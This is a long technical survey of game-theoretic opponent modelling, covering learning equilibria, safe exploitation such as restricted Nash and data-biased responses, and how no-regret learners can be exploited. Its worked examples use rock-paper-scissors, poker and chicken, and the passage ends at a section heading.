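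An observer who only tallied the players' moves might not notice that they were failing to predict each other. Under fictitious play, average play in matching pennies approaches equilibrium, as it does in any zero-sum game. But in almost every round, each player makes a definite choice while the other forecasts close to an even chance of either move, so their forecasts are wrong by about 50 percentage points.

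### Nachbar's impossibility result

Nachbar asked which sets of strategies players could consider possible without contradicting themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) summarises his answer as a conflict among four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Learnability | If the players use any strategies in the set, their forecasts of each other become accurate |
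| Consistency | The set contains at least a nearly best response to each player's beliefs |
| Caution and symmetry | If the set contains a strategy, it also contains simple variants for both players, such as the same rule with the actions relabelled |
| Purity | For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that always picks an action to which the randomised one gives at least some minimum probability |

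Nachbar proved that in a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy all four conditions. If the players are impatient enough, the result applies whenever neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. If they are patient, it still applies to games in which the most a player can guarantee with a fixed action is less than the most it could get by responding to the opponent's strategy, even if the opponent chose that strategy to minimise the player's payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, the guaranteed payoff is −1 and the payoff from responding is 0. In the earlier game where both players earn 10 for matching, they are 0 and 5. The result does not apply to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defection is dominant in each round.

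The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". For any deterministic strategy in matching pennies, there is an opposing strategy that works out its next move and always beats it. By caution and symmetry, this evil twin is among the strategies the player considers possible. By learnability, the player would learn to predict the twin if they played each other. The player would then see that its own strategy was losing every round, so the strategy can't be a best response to its beliefs. So no deterministic strategy in the set is a best response. A randomised one can't be either, because every deterministic strategy it mixes would also have to be a best response, and by purity at least one of those is in the set.

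Nachbar's earlier paper left open whether players could avoid this result by randomising and optimising only approximately. The 2003 paper shows that they can't. This is a serious problem for type-based modelling when both agents use it. Suppose two agents each consider every strategy that depends only on the last ten rounds, or every strategy that a program of some fixed kind can carry out. Each of these sets contains all the simple variants of its strategies, so if the agents can learn to predict every strategy in the set, their own best responses will lie outside it.

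### Do players need to learn so much?

Norman argues that Nachbar's version of learnability is too demanding, because players only need to predict the behaviour that rational opponents would produce. In the game where both players earn 10 for matching, the evil twin of "always play A" is "always play B", and both earn nothing when these strategies meet. A twin that had learned to predict its opponent would switch to A, so the player doesn't need to prepare for a twin that always plays B.

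Norman proves that players will approach equilibrium if their strategies are nearly optimal and they learn to predict the play that those strategies produce. In one example, the players play a coordination game like this one and know that strategies depend on at most a certain number of past rounds. Each gives equal prior weight to all such strategies. If the limit is high enough, some nearly optimal strategies within it lead the players to match eventually and then keep matching. The players have to know the limit because otherwise a strategy that had looked familiar so far could still do something new in the distant future.

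In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, however, the evil twin benefits from its behaviour. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius" and proves that the conflict remains in these games, at least when the players are impatient. So two agents that learn about each other have better prospects when they try to agree on a convention than when each tries to outguess the other.

### Strategies that include their own best responses

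An agent might try to predict its counterpart by running the counterpart's program. But if that program also runs the agent's, neither calculation finishes.

Leike and colleagues avoid this regress with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs. An agent can query it to learn whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may itself query the oracle, which creates a risk of paradox. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then output the opposite, making either definite answer false. A reflective oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers this program's query by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. If a program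 might run forever without producing an output, the oracle can divide the missing probability between 0 and 1 in any proportion.

Leike and colleagues then consider all strategies that a program can compute with the oracle's help. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy. A program with the oracle can also compute a belief over the whole set and a best response to that belief, so the best response is in the set too. To choose between actions a and b, whose expected values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, the agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

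(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If a is worth 0.7 and b is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the agent chooses a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is a best response. This randomness lets two agents in matching pennies mix their moves in a way that keeps both of their forecasts correct.

Wyeth and colleagues explain that Nachbar's result doesn't apply to the set because the result requires purity, which the set lacks. The set contains a randomised strategy that, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle expects from program number t on a list of all programs. Every deterministic strategy in the set is on that list, so each one eventually picks an action to which the randomised strategy gives no probability. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply either, because this construction doesn't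 allow payoffs to change by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust beliefs finely enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

The 2016 paper suggested that these strategies meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but didn't prove it. Wyeth and colleagues construct the set explicitly, along with a prior that covers all of it. They prove that Bayesian players with this prior, in a known and computable repeated game, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues also extend the method to players with more than two actions or different sets of actions, and apply it to agents that predict their own future choices.

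### When the agents don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the agents also have to learn the rules and payoffs. Leike and colleagues give an example with two Bayesian agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. Agent 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds but could win all of them by always playing heads. Agent 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each agent's prior assigns a very high probability to getting zero reward forever if it departs from its routine. Neither agent ever tests this belief, so each can keep playing badly forever even though it correctly predicts the results of its own routine.

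Thompson sampling solves this problem by making the agent explore. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best strategy under that hypothesis for a while. It then updates its beliefs and picks again. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, an agent that gave the rock-heavy type a probability of 0.63 would act as if it were certain of that type 63% of the time. Because the agent sometimes picks unlikely hypotheses, it eventually tries actions that look bad under its prior.

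Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can produce, they approach equilibrium in any computable game, even if they start out unaware of each other. For any margin ε, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. A best response here is the best the agent can do from its current position, so a strategy can meet this standard even if the agent's earlier exploration permanently ruined its prospects.

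These results do not yet provide a practical algorithm. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer, but the program can't compute how close its current guess is. The theorems also don't establish how many rounds the agents need. All the agents must use the same oracle, although different reflective oracles can settle the undecided cases differently. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, but they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

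### Learning to cooperate with a partner that adapts

When two players are cooperating, neither wants to outguess the other, so this case might seem easier. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether a learner, Alice, can always earn as much in the long run as she would have with the best fixed action. She knows the payoffs but not the strategy of her partner, Bob. Their measure of regret, unlike the usual one, accounts for how Bob would have behaved if Alice had acted differently.

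The answer is no when a partner is unforgiving. Suppose one possible Bob rewards Alice with 2 a round for as long as she plays action 1, but holds her to 1 a round forever if she ever plays action 2. Another possible Bob does the reverse. Alice's first move may limit her to 1 a round before she has learned which Bob she faces. Her best strategy against both is to choose an action by tossing a coin and stick to it, which earns 1.5 a round on average.

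Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners. If Bob is forgiving, then whatever has happened so far, Alice can commit to an action and earn the same long-run average as if she had played it from the start. They show that Alice can still fail in a game with N actions where she earns 1 for matching Bob's action and 0 otherwise.

If Alice eventually settles on one action, Bob can play at random until she has almost certainly done so. He then picks the action she was least likely to settle on and matches it whenever she has just played it, but otherwise keeps playing at random. Alice has probably settled on a different action, so she earns only 1/N. If Alice keeps exploring forever, Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action and play at random for longer than that. He would match any action she kept playing for long enough, but she almost always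 switches too soon.

With ten actions, Alice's shortfall is at least about 0.8 a round if she is sure to settle and 0.9 if she is sure to keep exploring. She can do better by choosing between these at random, but Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any learning algorithm there is a forgiving partner that leaves her with a shortfall of at least about 0.32. Designing this partner requires full knowledge of her algorithm, and in some cases no computer program could carry out its strategy. It is still unknown whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable, forgiving partner.

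A less contrived partner can cause similar trouble. Suppose Alice has played A for 1,000 rounds with a partner that uses fictitious play, and then tries B. Her partner will keep playing A for about another 1,000 rounds because of belief inertia. If she tries B for only 100 rounds, she will wrongly conclude that it is never worthwhile. The agents in the Thompson sampling theorem discount future payoffs, so a reward that far away may matter little to them, but Alice cares about her average payoff over an infinite game.

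Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts only when it has a reason to. One version assumes that Bob uses the simplest strategy that is a best response to his beliefs about Alice. If he is certain that she will always play action 1, he has no reason to add a threat to punish action 2. If he thinks she will always play the same action, but that it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, he has a reason to adapt to her choice. Another version limits how many levels deep Bob can reason about Alice, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. They do not give a learning algorithm with a guarantee under either assumption.

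## How far should an agent act on a model that may be wrong?

An agent can sometimes act fully on its best estimate of a counterpart even when it is unsure of that estimate. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, prove that a strategy's expected payoff against a range of possible counterparts equals its payoff against a single counterpart that plays the probability-weighted average of their strategies. In the earlier example, the agent gave the rock-heavy type a probability of 0.63 and expected rock 44% of the time. If only the next round matters, it should play paper, just as it would if it knew that the counterpart played rock 44% of the time.

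This result assumes that the agent's beliefs cover everything the counterpart might do, but they may not cover a change of strategy. Ganzfried and Sun give the example of a player that looks cautious by chance and then decides to take advantage of that reputation. An agent that can't assign probabilities to such changes can still limit how much it would lose from them. In a two-player zero-sum game, it does this by limiting its own exploitability.

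### A hedge and a blend

Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors still believes that its opponent plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, but will accept an exploitability of at most 1/3. The obvious compromise is to play paper in a third of rounds, chosen at random, and play uniformly in the rest. If the model is right, paper earns 1/4 a round on average and uniform play earns nothing, so this blend earns 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12.

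The agent can earn twice as much by playing paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3. Against the model, paper earns 1/4 and rock breaks even, so this hedge earns 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6.

| Strategy | Payoff if the model is right | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Blend | 1/12 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
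| Hedge | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The blend and the hedge are equally exploitable, but the blend plays scissors in 2/9 of rounds, and scissors loses to the move the agent expects most. With those rounds of scissors, the agent breaks even against paper, which is more protection than it needs because it would accept a loss of 1/3. The hedge drops scissors and keeps rock, which protects the agent against scissors.

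No strategy within the limit does better. The payoff against the model is 1/4 × (P(paper) − P(scissors)), where P(move) is the probability that the agent plays that move. To lose no more than 1/3 against scissors, the agent must keep P(paper) − P(rock) at or below 1/3, and to lose no more than 1/3 against paper, it must keep P(rock) − P(scissors) at or below 1/3. Adding the two inequalities shows that P(paper) − P(scissors) is at most 2/3, so the payoff is at most 1/6.

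An agent that accepts an exploitability of 1/3 therefore gets two-thirds of the gain that always playing paper would bring, and getting the remaining third would add another 2/3 of exploitability. But a well-designed hedge doesn't always beat a blend. In matching pennies the agent chooses only one number, the probability of heads, so every strategy that leans towards the best response is a blend of it with uniform play. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that the blend gives the best possible trade-off there. If the agent gives the best response a weight of λ and a win is worth 1, it earns 1 − λ less than it could have when the model is right and up to 1 + λ less when the model is wrong.

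### Restricted Nash responses

It is much harder to find the best hedge in a game with millions of decisions. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, proposed choosing the strategy that earns the most against the model among all those with an exploitability of at most ε, but nobody could compute this for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a more practical method. The agent assumes that its counterpart follows the model m with probability p and otherwise plays freely, choosing whatever is worst for the agent. It then finds the strategy s that maximises

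p × u(s, m) + (1 − p) × [min over t of u(s, t)]

Such a strategy is called a restricted Nash response. It is one player's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, where a hidden chance event before each round forces the counterpart to follow the model with probability p. Programs that solve ordinary zero-sum games can therefore solve this one. At p = 0 the response is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

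With the game value subtracted, the agent maximises p times its gain against the model minus (1 − p) times its exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is uniform play if p is below 2/3, the hedge if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is above 8/9. An agent with p = 0.75 should therefore hedge. Hedging gains an expected 0.75 × 1/6 − 0.25 × 1/3, or about 0.04 a round, while always playing paper would lose about 0.06.

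A restricted Nash response with p above zero earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. If another strategy earned more without being more exploitable, it would score higher on the formula, and the agent would have chosen it. So an agent can decide how much exploitability to accept and then adjust p until the response fits that limit.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded up to 5 million hands, built a model from the frequencies and computed a response to it. They then played every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. The table shows the results for strategies aimed at A60, a weak program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player that always folds loses 750.

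| Strategy | Winnings against A60 | Average against all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to the same model | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 56 |

Every best response designed for a program other than A60 lost to A60, even though A60 was so weak that the near-equilibrium strategy beat it comfortably. A best response could also win much less when the real opponent differed only slightly from the model. S1399 and S1239 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, yet the best response to S1399 won 118 from that program and only 75 from S1239. The restricted response won 112 from S1399 and 105 from S1239, because it relied on weaknesses that the two programs shared.

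Johanson and colleagues then built players that switched among four of these responses according to their results so far. In 1,000-hand matches against two unfamiliar programs, the player that used restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, while the one that used best responses did poorly.

Ganzfried and Sun think it is too cautious to assume that a counterpart that departs from the model will do whatever hurts the agent most. They suggest that if the agent is fairly confident in its model, it should consider only counterparts that differ slightly from the model. Suppose each of the three probabilities in the rock-paper-scissors model may be wrong by up to d. Always playing paper then earns at least 1/4 − 2d, and the hedge earns at least 1/6 − d. Paper has the better guarantee if d is below 1/12, or about eight percentage points. This approach suits ordinary sampling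 error, but it does not protect the agent against a counterpart that has changed its strategy completely.

### Trusting the model where there is evidence

A single value of p assigns the same reliability to every part of the model, even though an agent may have seen its counterpart's opening move thousands of times and its reply to a rare bet only once. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that restricted Nash responses could do badly for this reason. They tested an agent against a slightly over-aggressive poker program. With fewer than 100,000 recorded games, raising p made the agent more exploitable and reduced its winnings against the real program. In situations missing from the recorded games, the model predicted by default that the program would call (match the bet), so the agent learned to exploit a habit for which it had no evidence.

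Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate value of p for each situation. If the agent has seen the counterpart act n times in a situation, one version sets

p = P_max × n / (n + s)

where P_max is the most the agent will ever trust the model and s controls how fast trust grows. With both equal to 1, p is 0 with no observations, 0.5 after one and about 0.91 after ten. Where the agent has no data, it assumes a worst-case counterpart.

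The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Dirichlet prior acts like a set of imaginary observations, and an agent may not know which ones to start from. Johanson and Bowling prove that when P_max is 1, the data-biased response has the best guaranteed payoff over all Dirichlet priors equivalent to at most s imaginary observations per situation. As real observations accumulate, the choice of prior matters less and the agent can trust its model more.

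Data-biased responses were useful with any amount of data. With only 100 or 1,000 recorded games they gained very little, but they did not do worse than the equilibrium strategy, as restricted Nash responses had. They also worked with recordings of the program playing against itself, which had been useless for restricted Nash responses because such games never reach many of the situations that matter. Removing the invented default was not enough by itself, because a version that relied fully on the model after one observation still fitted the model's noise.

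### Gifts

All these methods risk earning less than the game value. In a repeated game, an agent can sometimes exploit its counterpart without this risk by wagering only what the counterpart has already given away. Wagering past winnings is unsafe because some of them come from luck.

Suppose an agent plays uniformly in the first round of rock-paper-scissors. If it wins a point, it risks that point by playing paper in the second round. Otherwise it plays uniformly again. A counterpart that knows this plays scissors after losing the first round. The agent expects zero from the first round and loses a point in the second a third of the time, so its expected total is −1/3. Its mistake was to treat the point it won as safe to risk, when it had been equally likely to lose a point in the first round.

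Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can safely wager gifts instead. A gift is a mistake that costs the counterpart something in expectation even while the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. More exactly, a counterpart's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. Folding an unbeatable poker hand is an example. The agent keeps a balance k, starting at zero, and after each round updates it by

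new k = k + u(s, a) − v

Here s is the agent's strategy for the round, including its randomisation, and a is the action the counterpart took. The agent's luck therefore doesn't affect the balance. In each round, the agent may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most k.

The balance can never become negative, because a strategy's exploitability is the most it can lose relative to the game value. The agent's expected total over T rounds is T × v plus the expected final balance, so it is at least T × v against any counterpart. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this kind of safe exploitation was impossible.

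Plain rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move earns zero against uniform play. Even if a counterpart plays rock a thousand times in a row, the agent's balance does not grow, so a strictly safe agent can never play paper more than a third of the time.

This changes if the game has a fourth move that lets the counterpart pass, which gives the agent half a point whatever the agent plays. If the counterpart passes once, the agent's balance rises to 0.5, and the agent can then play paper with probability 3/4 and rock with probability 1/4. If the counterpart then plays scissors, the expected payoff is −0.5 and the balance returns to zero. If it plays rock, the expected payoff is 0.75 and the balance rises to 1.25, which lets the agent play paper every time.

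In poker, an agent can't observe what its opponent would have done with other cards. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a cautious way to count gifts when both players show their cards at the end. The agent assumes that the opponent would have played as well as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and counts only the value of the mistake it saw.

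An agent that accepts a little risk doesn't have to wait for gifts. McCracken and Bowling's earlier rule adds a small allowance to the balance each round, such as β/t in round t. With β = 1, this comes to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The average allowance per round shrinks to zero, but as Jeary and Turrini point out, the rule is safe only in the limit of an infinitely long game. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee when the safe strategy uses every action, as uniform play does in rock-paper-scissors. Its method keeps the total expected loss below a constant, however long the match, while winnings against an exploitable counterpart can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a game without gifts, an agent that insists on no expected loss therefore gives up large winnings that a small fixed allowance would let it pursue.

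### Checking a strategy before playing it

An agent must choose a value of p to use a restricted response, but it has little basis for choosing one when it has just met its counterpart. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* proposed an early method for learning how far to exploit a counterpart. The agent keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the counterpart's own, and starts to exploit the counterpart once it has enough observations. The method's guarantee holds only with high probability, because the set may not include the counterpart's strategy.

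*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) separates the evidence for a model from the guarantee of safety. Its main experiments use Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting. The agent starts an 800-hand match with a near-equilibrium strategy and reconsiders it in four steps at set points during the match.

1. **Look for confirmed deviations.** The agent groups similar situations, such as holding a pair and facing a raise, and counts the counterpart's actions in each group. It puts a confidence sequence around each frequency, which is a series of intervals that, with high probability, all contain the true value. An ordinary confidence interval would give too many false alarms if the agent checked it after every hand. The agent acts on a frequency only if the whole interval is more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency,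 and it keeps the chance of any false alarm in a match to at most 5%.

2. **Build a conservative model.** The agent assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If an equilibrium player would raise 10% of the time and the interval runs from 28% to 50%, the model adds 18 percentage points to the equilibrium probability of raising. Everywhere else, it assumes equilibrium play.

3. **Compute a restricted response.** The agent solves the modified game for one of seven values of p between 0 and 0.9, applying p separately at each decision as data-biased responses do.

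4. **Check the result.** Before playing the new strategy, the agent computes what a perfect opponent could win from it in the original game. It adopts the strategy only if this exploitability is within a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips per hand. If not, it tries a lower p. It may try up to two higher values if the strategy passes.

The check in the last step doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. In Leduc, the check took about three thousandths of a second, while computing a response took almost seven seconds.

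Li and Huang first measured how much a restricted response can achieve with a perfect model. Against one opponent that called far too often, the restricted response with p = 0.5 made 46% of the best response's gain and had 6% of its exploitability. The trade-off varied a lot between opponents. A response within the budget could gain almost nothing against a nearly perfect opponent, yet the best response to that opponent was the most exploitable strategy they plotted.

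They then ran several methods against 24 scripted opponents. Half of the opponents made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. The binary rule in the table tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands and switches to a full best response only once its winnings confirm the weakness. The blend plays a best response to the conservative model half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise.

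| Method | Gain in chips per hand | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary rule | 0.034 | 11 | No limit |
| Blend | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |

Their method gained 6.2 times as much as the binary rule, which kept paying for inconclusive tests and lost money against three opponents. The blend gained slightly more than their method, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget. Both used the same model, so the difference came from how they acted on it. A best response to a nearly perfect player makes extreme choices to win tiny amounts, and a blend keeps half of the resulting exploitability.

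The restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 did almost as well and happened to stay within the budget. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the restricted response, and the check mainly protects the agent from choosing p badly. On a smaller set of opponents, for example, fixing p at 0.7 would have exceeded the budget by 65%.

Li and Huang also tested the method against three adaptive adversaries in each of three games: Leduc, a larger version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about hidden dice. One adversary computed a perfect response whenever the agent changed strategy. Another showed the agent a false weakness and then exploited its response. In 36,000 hands, the expected loss never exceeded the agent's computed figure by more than a numerical tolerance of 0.005. In Leduc, the perfect responder took at most 0.063 chips in any hand, compared with an average of 1.79 when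 the agent had no budget. In a separate comparison on Liar's Dice, the method gained 5.8 times as much as the binary rule.

The guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's because it applies to each hand. A perfect opponent could in principle win 0.15 chips in every hand, or 120 over an 800-hand match, while an agent that wagers only gifts has no expected loss over the whole match.

### When evidence arrives slowly

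Li and Huang's agent captured less than a fifth of the gain that perfect knowledge would have allowed, largely because it couldn't confirm its opponents' weaknesses in time. Showing that an opponent raises 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations of the relevant situation, but an 800-hand match provided only 40 to 155 for each group. With a detector designed for longer matches, the agent acted against only one of the twelve slightly flawed opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

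An agent can also miss an opponent's large mistakes if they happen in a rare situation. In the bigger version of Leduc, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response. The agent earned nothing extra from them in 800 hands, because it almost never saw the situation in which they blundered.

An agent could look for evidence by steering play towards situations that would provide it, but this means leaving its safe strategy. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same limit to exploratory strategies as to all others. If the agent's original strategy guarantees v_ref and it accepts a loss of ρ, it may use only strategies that guarantee at least v_ref − ρ. That guarantee holds even if the agent finds nothing useful.

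### Games too large to solve

To compute exploitability exactly, an agent has to consider every possible reply to its strategy. This is practical in Leduc, which has 288 distinct situations for the players, but not in two-player no-limit hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. Johanson and colleagues treated similar poker hands as identical to shrink limit hold'em from about 10^18 states to 6 billion, and noted that a strategy's exploitability may differ between the full game and the smaller one.

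Agents for large games usually start from a somewhat exploitable strategy, so they can't guarantee the game value even before they try to exploit anyone. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's original strategy instead of the game value. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly requires only that adapting to an opponent doesn't make the agent more exploitable. Milec and colleagues avoid searching the whole game by computing restricted responses to a limited depth and estimating the value of positions beyond it. Their guarantees weaken as those estimates become less accurate.

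### Games that are not zero-sum

Exploitability is a much less meaningful measure when the players' interests partly agree. In a two-player zero-sum game, a counterpart that hurts the agent also helps itself, so it makes sense to prepare for one that tries. In a mixed-motive game, the worst-case counterpart may have to hurt itself to hurt the agent. Equilibrium strategies are also no longer safe in mixed-motive games such as seven-player Diplomacy.

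The chair buyer shows how cautious worst-case reasoning can be. In the worst case, the seller walks away whenever the buyer holds out, so a buyer that wants the best guaranteed outcome accepts £800 at once, however likely a concession is. Suppose the buyer instead gives weight p to its counting model, which puts the probability of a concession at 11/12, and the remaining weight to the worst case. Holding out is then worth p × 11/12 × £120 = £110p, and accepting is worth £100, so the buyer should hold out only if p is above 10/11. But this calculation ignores the fact that a seller with no other customer would lose a profitable sale by walking away.

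Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, proposes a compromise. The agent assumes that, with probability ε, its counterpart tries to minimise the agent's payoff, and otherwise plays a best response in its own interest. The agent then plays a best response to this mixture. Ganzfried illustrates the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's listed first.

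| | Counterpart swerves | Counterpart goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the game's only equilibrium with randomisation, each driver swerves 90% of the time. Always swerving has the best worst case, a payoff of at least −1. In a safe equilibrium, the agent can keep the 90% strategy if ε is at most 0.1, and should always swerve if ε is higher. In other games, the agent's strategy for intermediate values of ε can be neither an equilibrium strategy nor the safest one.

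A counterpart can count as "irrational" in this model without being foolish or malicious, for example because it values the outcomes differently from how the agent thinks it does, or has calculated a different equilibrium. If the agent has an opponent model, it can use that in place of the hostile behaviour. This extends restricted Nash responses to mixed-motive games and games with more than two players. Ganzfried proves that a safe equilibrium always exists, and that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The agent also has no fixed limit on its losses, because its protection depends on having chosen a suitable ε.

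Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, add such a limit. Their agent assumes that the counterpart follows the prediction with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the agent's strategy. It considers only strategies whose worst-case payoff is within r of the best payoff it could guarantee. In chicken, an agent that goes straight with probability x has a worst-case payoff of −1 − 9x, so with r = 0.9 it can go straight at most 10% of the time.

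If the counterpart knows the agent's strategy and acts in its own interest, a slightly larger r raises the agent's expected payoff from about −1.9 to about 0.1, because the counterpart does better by swerving once the agent goes straight more than 10% of the time. A hostile counterpart would still go straight and leave the agent with about −1.9.

The agent therefore needs to know which kind of counterpart it faces. Damer (2019), in *Cooperation in Games*, estimates p by comparing how well the counterpart's past moves fit the prediction with how well they fit a best response, and adjusts r according to the agent's losses so far. The method performed well even with forecasts from fictitious play, which Damer chose because it predicts poorly. But a counterpart that wants the agent to trust the forecasts can behave as predicted until p is high.

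## How can a counterpart exploit an agent that learns from its behaviour?

When an agent learns from its counterpart's moves, the counterpart controls what the agent learns from. A counterpart that knows the agent's learning rule may be able to calculate the agent's next move, or choose its own moves so that the agent later makes a bad choice.

### Following the leader

One way to learn is to choose whichever action would have earned the most so far. Computer scientists call this rule "follow the leader", and in fictitious play both players use it. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that the rule is optimal if each round's payoffs come independently from the same distribution. But an adversary who sets the payoffs can exploit it. Suppose the agent has two actions. In each round, the adversary works out which one the agent will choose, then gives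 that action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The agent never earns anything, while always choosing the better one would have earned an average of at least 1/2 per round, because one of the two actions pays 1 in every round.

An adversary can exploit any deterministic learning rule by running the rule itself to predict the agent's next action, as the "evil twin" does in Nachbar's proof. An agent facing such an adversary has to randomise its actions.

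### Regret and exponential weights

Regret compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the counterpart. Over n rounds, the average regret is

regret = (total for the best fixed action − total the agent earned) / n

A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the counterpart does. The best-known example is exponential weights. If U(a) is the total that action a would have earned so far, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the agent plays a with probability

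P(a) = (1 + ε)^U(a) / [sum over all actions b of (1 + ε)^U(b)]

The learning rate ε controls how quickly the agent moves towards actions that have done well. Suppose a win at rock-paper-scissors counts as 1, a tie as 1/2 and a loss as 0. If the counterpart has played rock ten times and paper and scissors five times each, paper would have earned 12.5, rock 10 and scissors 7.5. With ε = 0.1, the agent now plays paper 42% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 26%. If the counterpart keeps the same frequencies for 200 rounds, the probability of paper rises to 91%.

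With k actions and ε set to √(ln k / n), the expected average regret is at most

2√(ln k / n)

For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this regret bound is about 0.02 a round. It holds for any sequence of moves, so the agent doesn't need to model whether the counterpart is stationary, which type it is or how deeply it reasons. In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret also guarantees the agent nearly the value of the game.

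The agent does need to know what its other actions would have earned, but a buyer often learns only how the seller responded to the offer it made. The agent can then divide each payoff it receives by its probability of choosing that action, and record zero for the other actions. If it chose an action with probability 0.1 and earned 0.5, it records 5. These estimates are right on average but noisy, and Hartline gives a bound of 2.63√(k ln k / n) for a well-known algorithm of this kind. In the same example, that is about 0.05 a round.

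An agent can have low regret and still earn a low payoff, because regret is calculated as if the counterpart would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 14 and has no regret, since cooperating against the same moves would have earned it only 3. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 but has an average regret of 2 a round.

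### Teaching the learner to give way

A counterpart can exploit a no-regret learner by repeating one action whatever the learner does. In the earlier game of chicken, suppose the counterpart goes straight in every round. The learner gets −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight, so it learns to swerve, and the counterpart then gets 1 a round. The learner has almost no regret, because swerving was its best reply to a counterpart that always went straight.

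The Stackelberg value is the most a player can earn by committing first to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, to which the other player best-responds. In chicken it is 1. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an optimiser, a player that plans against a learner. The paper proves that an optimiser that knows the game can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if the learner has no weakly dominated actions. In every round, the optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the intended reply.

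In two-player zero-sum games, the Stackelberg value equals the game value, so the optimiser gains nothing extra. In other games, the Stackelberg value is at least as much as the optimiser would earn in any Nash equilibrium, and often more.

### Building up a misleading history

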